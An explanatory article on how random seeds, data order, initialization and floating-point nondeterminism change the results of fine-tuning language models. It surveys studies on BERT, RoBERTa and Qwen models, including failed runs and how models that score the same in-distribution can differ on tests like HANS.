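# How Random Seed and Data Order Change What a Fine-Tuned Language Model Does

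## What is random in a fine-tuning run, and how is its effect measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as sorting reviews, answering medical questions or declining harmful requests. Several parts of the procedure are random, including the choice of certain starting values and the order of the training examples. If a developer repeats the procedure with the same model, data and settings but different random choices, the result is a different model. The difference is often negligible, but sometimes one model fails at a task that the other has learned. People need to know which case applies when they compare two training methods using one run of each, or when they plan to retrain a model they have tested for safety.

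### Training, step by step

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first pretrain it to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large, general collection of text, which produces a base model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) point out in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that few companies can pay for pretraining. Most practitioners therefore fine-tune a base model that somebody else has published.

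Both stages work in the same way. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the answer in the training data. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so the program uses a small batch of examples each time. One full pass through the data is called an epoch.

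In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with 340 million weights (tiny by current standards), on several tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It has about 2,500 training examples, so a run of three epochs with batches of 16 takes roughly 470 gradient steps. The learning rate was 0.00002.

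The base model, data, method and settings make up the recipe, and a run is one execution of it. The random seed fixes the choices that the recipe leaves open. Programs rarely use true randomness. Instead, they compute a random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

### Where chance comes in

Pretraining does not give BERT a component that outputs "follows" or "does not follow", so Dodge and colleagues added a final layer, called a classifier head, with 2,048 weights. The program drew the starting values of these weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. This random draw, called the initialization, sets only 0.0006% of the model's weights, while the rest start at their pretrained values.

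Many current recipes add no head and use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. If W₀ is an original matrix with n₁ rows and n₂ columns, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has n₁ rows and r columns, A has r rows and n₂ columns, and α is a constant. The rank r is usually somewhere between 4 and 64, while the layers of a Llama model (Meta's open family) are thousands of units wide. By default, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation for its widely used training software, A starts with random entries and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, and every run begins as exactly the same function, namely the base model, whatever its seed.

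The runs part at the first step. The gradient for B contains A as a factor, and the gradient for A contains B. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the model would learn nothing, as Hayou and colleagues explain. With only B at zero, the first step leaves A alone and moves B. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Under plain gradient descent the first step changes W by

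−η(α/r)² G AᵀA

Two runs with different seeds that begin with the same batch have the same gradient G but different AᵀA. Ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights along G. LoRA first multiplies G by AᵀA, which keeps only r random directions out of n₂, and these differ between seeds. After that step the two models compute different functions, so their next gradients also differ.

This account applies only to standard LoRA. Making B random and A zero also preserves the base model at the start, but Hayou and colleagues found that it gave worse results on average, apparently because it requires smaller learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) makes both matrices non-zero, which changes the base model slightly before training begins; its experiments indicate that fine-tuning can correct this change. A variant called PiSSA computes the starting matrices from the base model's weights,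 so the seed has little or no effect on the initialization.

Data order is the next random choice. The program shuffles a fixed set of examples, usually reshuffling them for each epoch, and splits the shuffled list into batches. Two runs with different orders use the same examples equally often, but their weights change differently because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier batches.

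At each training step, dropout sets randomly chosen internal values of the model to zero (10% of them in the BERT recipe), which discourages the model from relying on any one value. Dropout is off during testing.

A single seed often controls all of these sources of randomness. In Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a common training program, the seed is 42 unless the user changes it, and shuffling uses the same seed unless the user sets a separate one. It is easy to change the seed without changing the data order by mistake. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports results over three seeds but discloses that the seed never reached the shuffling code. All three runs used the same data order, so the published spread reflects only initialization and dropout and is probably too small.

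Some variation remains even when two runs share every seed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that matrix multiplications normally repeat exactly on one device but may differ across chip designs. In training, results can vary even on one machine. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the library that much of this software is built on, lists several implementations of attention (the operation that relates the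 words of a text to one another) whose gradient computation is non-deterministic by default.

Such differences start in the last digits, but hundreds of gradient steps can enlarge them. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, say that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on two types of GPU can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions, which is one obstacle to exact replication.

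### Telling one random choice from another

When a single seed controls all these choices, changing it measures their combined effect. To separate initialization from data order, Dodge and colleagues gave each its own seed and ran every combination of 25 initializations and 25 orders, for a total of 625 runs on each of their smaller datasets. Averaging the results for one initialization over all 25 orders shows how good that initialization is, and averaging the results for one order over all 25 initializations does the same for the order.

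Holding the order fixed and varying only the initialization takes fewer runs, but the result might depend on which order the researcher fixed. To avoid this problem, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, repeat the measurement under many settings. For fine-tuning, they varied one factor over 10 values with everything else fixed, took the standard deviation of the scores, and did this again for 100 different settings of the other factors. The average of those 100 standard deviations is the factor's own contribution. They subtract the spread caused by the other factors from this average, then divide the difference by the overall standard deviation. A result above zero means that the factor outweighs all the others combined. Their factors also include which examples are labelled and how the data is split into training and test sets. Those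 two change the data, so a run with a new split no longer repeats the same recipe.

### What a spread in scores contains

An in-distribution test uses inputs of the same kind as the training data. For a model fine-tuned on film reviews, these could be film reviews held back from training. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as complaints about restaurants. Runs that agree closely on the first kind of test may diverge on the second.

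On either kind of test, scores can vary because the trained models differ, because the test has a finite number of items, or because the model produces its answers partly at random. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and turning those probabilities into text is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

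*Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard mathematics problems, distinguishes between a "training seed", which produces a new model, and an "evaluation seed", which only produces new answers from an existing model. In that paper, the training seed caused about fifty times as much variation as the evaluation seed. Repeated sampling can therefore give a narrow error bar for one model's score, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the recipe were run again. Greedy decoding removes nearly all of the sampling noise, though the paper notes that even greedy scores vary slightly.

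The finite test needs some arithmetic. Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of items from the same source. A test of n items estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If each run of a recipe faced its own fresh set of items, the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) would split into two parts:

observed variance ≈ run-to-run variance + p(1 − p)/n

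For a model at 76% on 1,000 items, the second part is 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000 = 0.000182. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points. Chance in the selection of items would spread the scores of equally good models over several points, with 95% of them within about 2.6 points of their true accuracy. The standard error would be 0.43 points on 10,000 items and 6.8 points on 40 items, the length of one mathematics test in *Projected Distillation*. When a model samples one answer per item, the formula already includes the decoding noise. Averaging several answers per item reduces the decoding noise but not the variation from the choice of items.

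*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three LoRA runs, scored with greedy decoding on 1,000 Greek items. Removing a sampling error of 1.35 points leaves √(4.4² − 1.35²), or about 4.2 points. The subtraction is approximate because the score is an average of three sub-scores, not a plain accuracy, but sampling error cannot account for most of the spread.

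In practice all runs usually face the same test, and the calculation changes. Some items are so easy that every run gets them right, and others defeat every run. Both affect the average score, but neither can make one run score higher than another. Only the items on which runs disagree can do that. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, makes the correction exact. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get item i wrong. If errors on different items are independent, luck contributes a variance of

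(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the true run-to-run variance. For a two-class task, the luck term equals the error rate divided by 2n if the runs are collectively calibrated. This means, for example, that on items where 70% of runs answer "yes", "yes" is correct 70% of the time. At 76% accuracy on 1,000 items, the luck term is 0.24/2,000, which gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points instead of 1.35.

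Jordan tested the idea on image classifiers, with 60,000 runs of one recipe. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test items beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck. Jordan also fine-tuned two language models on a paraphrase task, with 1,000 runs each. The correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21 for BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for BERT-large. The raw spread across seeds was therefore mostly noise for BERT-base and mostly real for BERT-large.

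### Equal scores, different answers

Accuracy counts correct answers without regard to which items they fall on. Take two runs tested on ten yes-or-no questions:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Run B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 60% |

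Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, define prediction consistency as the share of items on which two models give the same answer. Correct-consistency is the share on which both are right. In their example, two runs have the same accuracy but give the same answer to only two questions in ten, and those answers are correct, so both measures equal 20%. With more than two runs, they compute consistency for every pair and average the results.

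The table shows the worst case. On two-answer questions, two models that each have accuracy a, where a is above one half, must agree on at least 2a − 1 of the items. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the items, which is 52% at an accuracy of 60%. Real runs tend to agree more often than that. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and consistency averaged 95%, compared with 75% if errors were independent. Models from two different seeds still disagreed on about one answer in twenty.

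Consistency depends only on the final answers, so a narrow "yes" counts the same as a nearly certain one. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) therefore compares the runs' numerical outputs before a cutoff converts them to "yes" or "no".

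## How much does accuracy move when only the seed changes?

In 2020 much research on language tasks started from BERT, and researchers compared methods on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large a total of 2,100 times on four of these tests, varying only the initialization of the classifier head and the data order. In RTE, described earlier, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST whether a comment from a film review is positive. CoLA scores are correlations between the model's answers and the correct ones, multiplied here by 100, so guessing scores 0.

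| Test | Training examples | Runs | Earlier BERT scores | Best run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 625 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 625 | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 625 | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST | 67,000 | 225 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

The best of the 625 runs beat earlier published scores for the same model by about 7 points on RTE and 5.5 to 7 points on CoLA. On MRPC it also beat the published scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two newer models. Anyone who didn't know how many runs there were would have attributed these scores to a better method.

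Much of such a gain can come from picking the highest of many scores on a small test. RTE has only 277 validation items. If all 625 models had the same true accuracy of 70.4%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 2.3 points, by the formula in the previous section (error rate divided by 2n). The highest of 625 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Here that would be about 77.5%, almost exactly the 77.3% that Dodge and colleagues found as their best score. The real runs were not equally good, so this is only a rough guide, but it means the 77.3% is weak evidence of an unusually good model.

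In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained 50 models per task, chose the best one on half of the usual validation items and scored it on the other half. Choosing from too many runs lowered the expected score on the second half. They recommend choosing from 5 or 10 runs.

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether the initialization or the data order was responsible for the variation. On RTE the standard deviation was 6.9 points when both varied and still 6.6 or 6.7 when one was fixed, so the two contribute about equally. If each initialization changed accuracy by the same amount whatever the order, the two remaining variances would sum to the total, but 6.6² + 6.7² is 88 and 6.9² is only 48. By this arithmetic, about 85% of the variance on RTE comes from particular pairings of an initialization with an order, so an initialization that does badly with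 one order may do well with another.

Some initializations were still better than others on average. All four tasks use a head of the same shape, so the same random numbers can initialize it for any of them. One set of numbers ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. Nobody has explained why that set worked well.

### Why some runs learn nothing

On RTE and MRPC, the scores form two clusters. The lower cluster is near the score for always giving the most common answer (53% on RTE). A standard deviation of 6.9 points therefore covers both runs that learned the task and runs that did not.

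Researchers had proposed that the failures came from catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pretraining, or from datasets that were too small. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

To study forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE runs and restored the pretrained weights layer by layer, starting from the top, until the model could again predict missing words. This often took about 10 of the 24 layers in both groups, although the failed runs had lost more of the ability. The training loss of the failed runs stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. Forgetting normally means that a new skill displaces an old one, but these runs had learned no new skill, so the researchers concluded that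 the failure caused the forgetting.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained 25 models on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take, only one run failed, on CoLA. The extra failures came from training for too few gradient steps, since three passes through a small dataset amount to very few.

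The failed runs had vanishing gradients. The gradients shrank to nearly zero on their way back from the output to the lower layers, so only the top of the network changed. In a successful run, the lower gradients were also small at first, but they started growing after about 70 steps and ended nearly a hundred times larger than in a failed run.

Both teams traced the problem to the size of the early steps. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes each weight by an amount proportional to m/√v. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, but v catches up much more slowly. Dividing by too small a number makes the step too large. The original algorithm corrects for this at step t by multiplying the learning rate by

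√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The correction factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.61 at the 470th, roughly where a three-epoch RTE run ends. The version of Adam released with BERT omits the correction, so its steps were more than six times larger than intended at step 10 and still 1.6 times larger at the end. The BERT recipe included warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first tenth of training, but warmup alone did not prevent the failures.

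Zhang and colleagues found that 48% of RTE runs scored below 55% without Adam's bias correction, and that no runs failed with it. The omission had spread from the original BERT code into several popular libraries. It did little harm on large datasets, where most training happens after the correction factor is close to 1. Researchers working with small datasets had for some time attributed the failures to fine-tuning itself, when the software was causing them.

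Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. With 25 seeds per dataset, the results changed as follows.

| Test | Mean, usual recipe | SD, usual recipe | Mean, new recipe | SD, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The averages rose mainly because runs no longer failed. The best of the 25 runs improved by less than a point on MRPC and CoLA and by 3.6 points on RTE. A modest spread between runs doesn't prove that training worked. On RTE, the usual recipe averaged 50.9%, which is lower than the score from always guessing the more common label, so most of those runs had similar scores because they had failed.

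Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the pretrained weights in the top one to six layers with random values. Although this made far more of the starting weights random, it usually reduced the spread in results. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, a task similar to RTE, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. Training longer with all the pretrained layers in place did about as well, at 67.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They argue that the pretrained top layers had become too specialized in predicting missing words and slowed down learning.

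Early stopping reduces the compute wasted on failed runs but doesn't prevent failures. Dodge and colleagues noticed that bad runs usually look bad within the first epoch, and simulated a procedure that starts many runs and finishes only the promising ones. With enough compute for 20 complete runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 runs, train each for 30% of the full length, and finish only the best 11.

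### Newer studies

Recipes today generally use the corrected Adam, and many add no random classifier head. Large spreads have become less common but have not disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues (listed as Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) in the published version) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The seed made little difference on most of the GLUE tasks. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on QQP, where the model looks for duplicate questions, and 0.16 on QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence answers a question. On three SuperGLUE tasks, the standard deviation was above 12 points. No seed did best on every task, including 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky.

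RTE is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The five runs on the GLUE version averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On the SuperGLUE version they averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, as would happen if three runs reached about 85% and two stayed near chance. The training sets were almost the same size (2,490 and 2,500 examples), but Zhou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the GLUE version and 0.00002 for the SuperGLUE version. The higher rate may have caused some runs to fail by making their steps too large, which would fit what happened to BERT. But Zhou and colleagues also divided the data differently, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

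Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a large seed effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. The model sends each token through only 8 of its 256 parallel sub-networks, called experts, so it uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion weights at a time. To make it reason in Greek, they trained it with LoRA for one epoch on about 59,000 Greek questions with written-out reasoning, then repeated the training with two more seeds. The seed determined LoRA's random starting matrices and the data order.

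| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall score is the average of the mathematics, commonsense and logic scores. It was 7.5 points lower with seed 43 than with seed 42. The logic score was 20.6 points lower, which accounts for 6.9 points of that gap, and mathematics and commonsense together account for the other 0.6.

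The logic items ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, and the logic score is the model's average accuracy across these three classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed could cut accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. With the worse seed, the model answered "unknown" where it should have answered "true". This 67-point fall in one class takes 22 points off the logic score and about 7 off the overall score, which is enough to produce nearly all of the difference between the runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the shift as a change in the model's default answer rather than in its ability to reason. The worse run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of the items, so the scoring program had to search the rest of the text for an answer, and some of the lost points may reflect formatting.

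All three models reasoned in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos contrast this with the unstable accuracy, but they acknowledge that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. They rely more on the length of the reasoning, which stayed between 132 and 152 words, although in relative terms length varied slightly more than accuracy did. Training changed both length and language far more than the seed did. It cut the typical length from about 1,000 words to 150, a change too large for a 20-word difference between seeds to obscure, and it took reasoning in Greek from none of 1,000 answers to nearly all. For accuracy, the team had been comparing data selections and training schedules that differed by less than the 7.7-point range between the three seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written up.

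Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. The standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If seed 43 counts as a failed run, one failure in three attempts is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far smaller differences between three seeds. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which uses all of its weights for every token, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After eight epochs, average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 95.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The base model had scored 77.8%, so the gain was almost ninety times the standard deviation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was 63.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The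 largest spread in accuracy was 1.7 points, on a short and difficult mathematics contest. Some of the variation must come from decoding, because the models sampled their answers. For the GPQA score, which rests on 594 answers, sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

It is hard to say why the two Qwen studies disagree, because they differ in model type, language, number of epochs, batch size and scoring method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether routing tokens to experts makes a model more sensitive to the seed. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. If each run under a given recipe had a one-in-three chance of ending badly, three runs would all turn out well 30% of the time.

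### Data order and initialization

The finding that data order and initialization matter about equally comes from fine-tuning BERT-large on four binary classification tasks. On the three small datasets, Dodge and colleagues found a bigger gap between the best and worst initializations than between the best and worst orders, but on the larger SST dataset they found the reverse. They suggest that a large dataset gives the model more steps to move away from its starting point and more examples whose order can vary.

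Pecher and colleagues found that the effect of the seed on accuracy depends on the task. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven datasets and scored each random factor by the method described earlier, where a score above zero means the factor outweighs all the others combined. On tasks with two classes, data order averaged 0.25 and initialization 0.19. On tasks with more classes, data order averaged −0.14, and initialization averaged −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa. The change was steepest for BERT, whose data-order score fell from 0.45 on film-review sentiment to −0.55 on DBpedia, where the model sorts texts into many topics. Pecher and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of classes, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

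The two factors that change the data itself scored higher than either of these: the choice of examples to label (0.34 on average) and the split into training and test sets (0.52). The figure for the split also includes chance variation from the test items, because each new split changes them.

The same study also tested the effect of reordering examples that the model reads in its prompt and does not train on. With everything else fixed at one arbitrary choice, reordering the examples gave the scores of Flan-T5, a Google model, a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Averaged over many choices of the other factors, the standard deviation was only 0.9, so results from a single setting can be misleading. BERT's scores depend on how initialization and order are paired, which suggests that fine-tuning has the same problem. A researcher who fixes one initialization and tries several orders may find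 a large effect or almost none, depending on the initialization.

### How much of the spread is luck on the test?

Jordan argues that for well-trained networks, luck on the test accounts for nearly all of the spread in test scores. After 64 epochs of training, the scores of the 60,000 image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03. The argument depends on errors being independent, so that a run that gets one picture wrong is no more likely to get another wrong. The errors were very nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the models recognized one picture and 60.7% recognized another. If those results were independent, 21.97% of the models would recognize both, and 21.83% did.

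The results of Zhou and colleagues can be used to test the argument on language tasks. With two possible answers, two runs disagree on item i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), where εᵢ is again the share of runs that get the item wrong. Averaging this over all items gives the disagreement rate d, which is 100% minus the prediction consistency. Jordan's luck term then simplifies to d/(2n). The last column of the table gives its square root, which is the standard deviation expected if the five runs were equally accurate and their errors were independent.

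| Task | Test items | Consistency | Observed SD (points) | SD expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 96.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 96.8% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BoolQ | 1,886 | 94.8% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 98.1% | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| MRPC | 408 | 92.2% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 277 | 92.8% | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| WiC | 1,200 | 79.1% | 2.83 | 0.93 |
| COPA | 100 | 67.6% | 12.83 | 4.02 |
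| MultiRC | 4,848 | 76.2% | 12.21 | 0.50 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 500 | 71.8% | 18.22 | 1.68 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so a twofold discrepancy means little. Chance alone could therefore explain the variation in accuracy on QQP, QNLI, BoolQ, MRPC and the GLUE version of RTE, while SST-2 is borderline. There is little sign that any seed gave a better model than another on these tasks. Individual answers still change. Two runs on QQP typically disagree on about 1,600 examples, but the gains and losses almost cancel out.

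On WiC, COPA, MultiRC and the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the observed spread is 3 to 24 times what chance would produce, so the errors cannot have been independent. When a run fails and gives the same answer to everything, it gets whole groups of items wrong together, and the errors don't cancel out. The Greek model that answered "unknown" to most of the true statements is a milder example of this.

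In Jordan's own runs on MRPC, the differences between seeds were mostly luck for BERT-base and mostly real for BERT-large. The 15% of BERT-base seeds that did best on the validation items scored only 0.09 points above average on the test items, so choosing a seed by its validation score would have been pointless. BERT-large runs that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, so Jordan accepts that it makes sense to train BERT-large several times and keep the best model.

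The luck term may also account for much of the spread in Mosbach and colleagues' stabilized RTE runs. They attribute the remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points to differences in generalization, since all the runs fitted the training data almost perfectly. But an average accuracy of 67.3% on 278 items implies a luck term of about 2.4 points, if the runs are collectively calibrated in the sense explained above. That leaves a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points for real differences between the models.

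### When is the spread large?

Learning rate and length of training most clearly affect how much accuracy varies between seeds. Jordan's image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.56 points after 4 epochs, nearly all of it from differences in true accuracy. After 64 epochs it was 0.15 points, and nearly all of that was luck. Doubling the best learning rate raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the variance in true accuracy grew about fivefold, and average accuracy began to fall at the same point. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is usually the highest that doesn't cause real differences between runs. If that holds for fine-tuning, real variation between seeds would be a sign that the learning rate is too high, as it was for BERT without the correction.

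Ren and colleagues tested their three models at several points during training, and the scores often varied more partway through than at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the standard deviation was 3.6 points after 20 steps, when the average score had temporarily dropped from 61.8% to 40.8%, and 0.2 points after 640 steps. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 2.5 points after the first epoch and 0.8 after the eighth. The spread was largest while the models were changing fastest, so a recipe that stops at that stage will produce less repeatable models than one that continues. This may have affected the Greek models, which were trained for only one epoch, although that epoch had about 1,850 steps, compared with 80 per epoch in the mathematics study.

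Dataset size matters less than researchers once assumed. Across the 13 tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested, its correlation with the standard deviation was only −0.25. MultiRC, with 27,000 training examples, was among the least stable tasks, while the GLUE version of RTE, with 2,490, was among the most stable. This is consistent with small datasets causing instability mainly because models train on them for fewer steps. Model size doesn't determine stability on its own either. BERT-large was much less stable than BERT-base, but Qwen3-14B, which has about forty times as many weights as BERT-large, varied very little.

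How much the result moves also depends on the score used. An average over thousands of items with unrelated errors will hardly change, even if many individual answers do. But a score that depends on one decision boundary, or on whether the model writes its answer in the requested format, can change by tens of points between two runs that differ only in seed.

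## Do models with the same test score behave alike on unfamiliar inputs?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from in-distribution tests, where runs that trained properly usually had similar scores. Luck on the test could explain much of the remaining spread. A 2019 experiment showed that models with such similar scores can still differ enormously on inputs unlike their training data.

### A hundred runs of one recipe

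McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a collection of more than 400,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The runs shared the same pretrained weights, data and settings, and differed only in the initialization of the classifier head and the data order.

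On the MNLI development set, which contains 9,815 pairs of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Luck could account for most of that range. Two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the pairs on average, which implies a luck term of at most 0.19 points by the formula in the previous section. The best and worst of 100 equally good runs would then be about 0.9 points apart, compared with the 1.2 points observed. All 100 runs got the same 526 pairs wrong, and some of those pairs appear to have incorrect labels.

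McCoy and colleagues then gave the same 100 models a different test, called HANS. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had designed HANS to detect a shortcut: answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails on this item:

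- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The two sentences contain the same words, but the subject and object have changed places, so the first does not entail the second. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. A model that always used the shortcut would score 0% on items like this one. The shortcut gives the right answer on other HANS items, and some items test narrower versions of it. HANS has 30 types of item, with 1,000 examples of each generated from templates.

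*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports the following accuracies, in percent, for the 100 runs. In the five item types in the middle of the table, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the correct answer is "not entailment".

| Test items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
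| Added phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Items that the shortcut gets right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |

These differences are too large to be due to luck. With an average accuracy of 19% on 1,000 items, luck would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but the observed standard deviation is 17 points.

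A run could also score well on the middle rows by answering "not entailment" more often on all items, but it would then lose points on the items that the shortcut gets right. Every run scored at least 93% on those items overall, although accuracy on the ones with two nouns joined by "and" fell as low as 72%. The better runs must therefore have used word order to some extent. Even so, the best run got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, and every run failed on almost all the passives, treating "The senators were helped by the managers" as proof that "The senators helped the managers".

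*Right for the Wrong Reasons* had reported a single result for BERT-base on the swapped sentences, 0%, and called it a notable failure. That figure was the bottom of the range. With a different seed, the same base model and training data could produce a model that got two thirds of the swapped sentences right.

### Several rules fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but they may behave differently in use.

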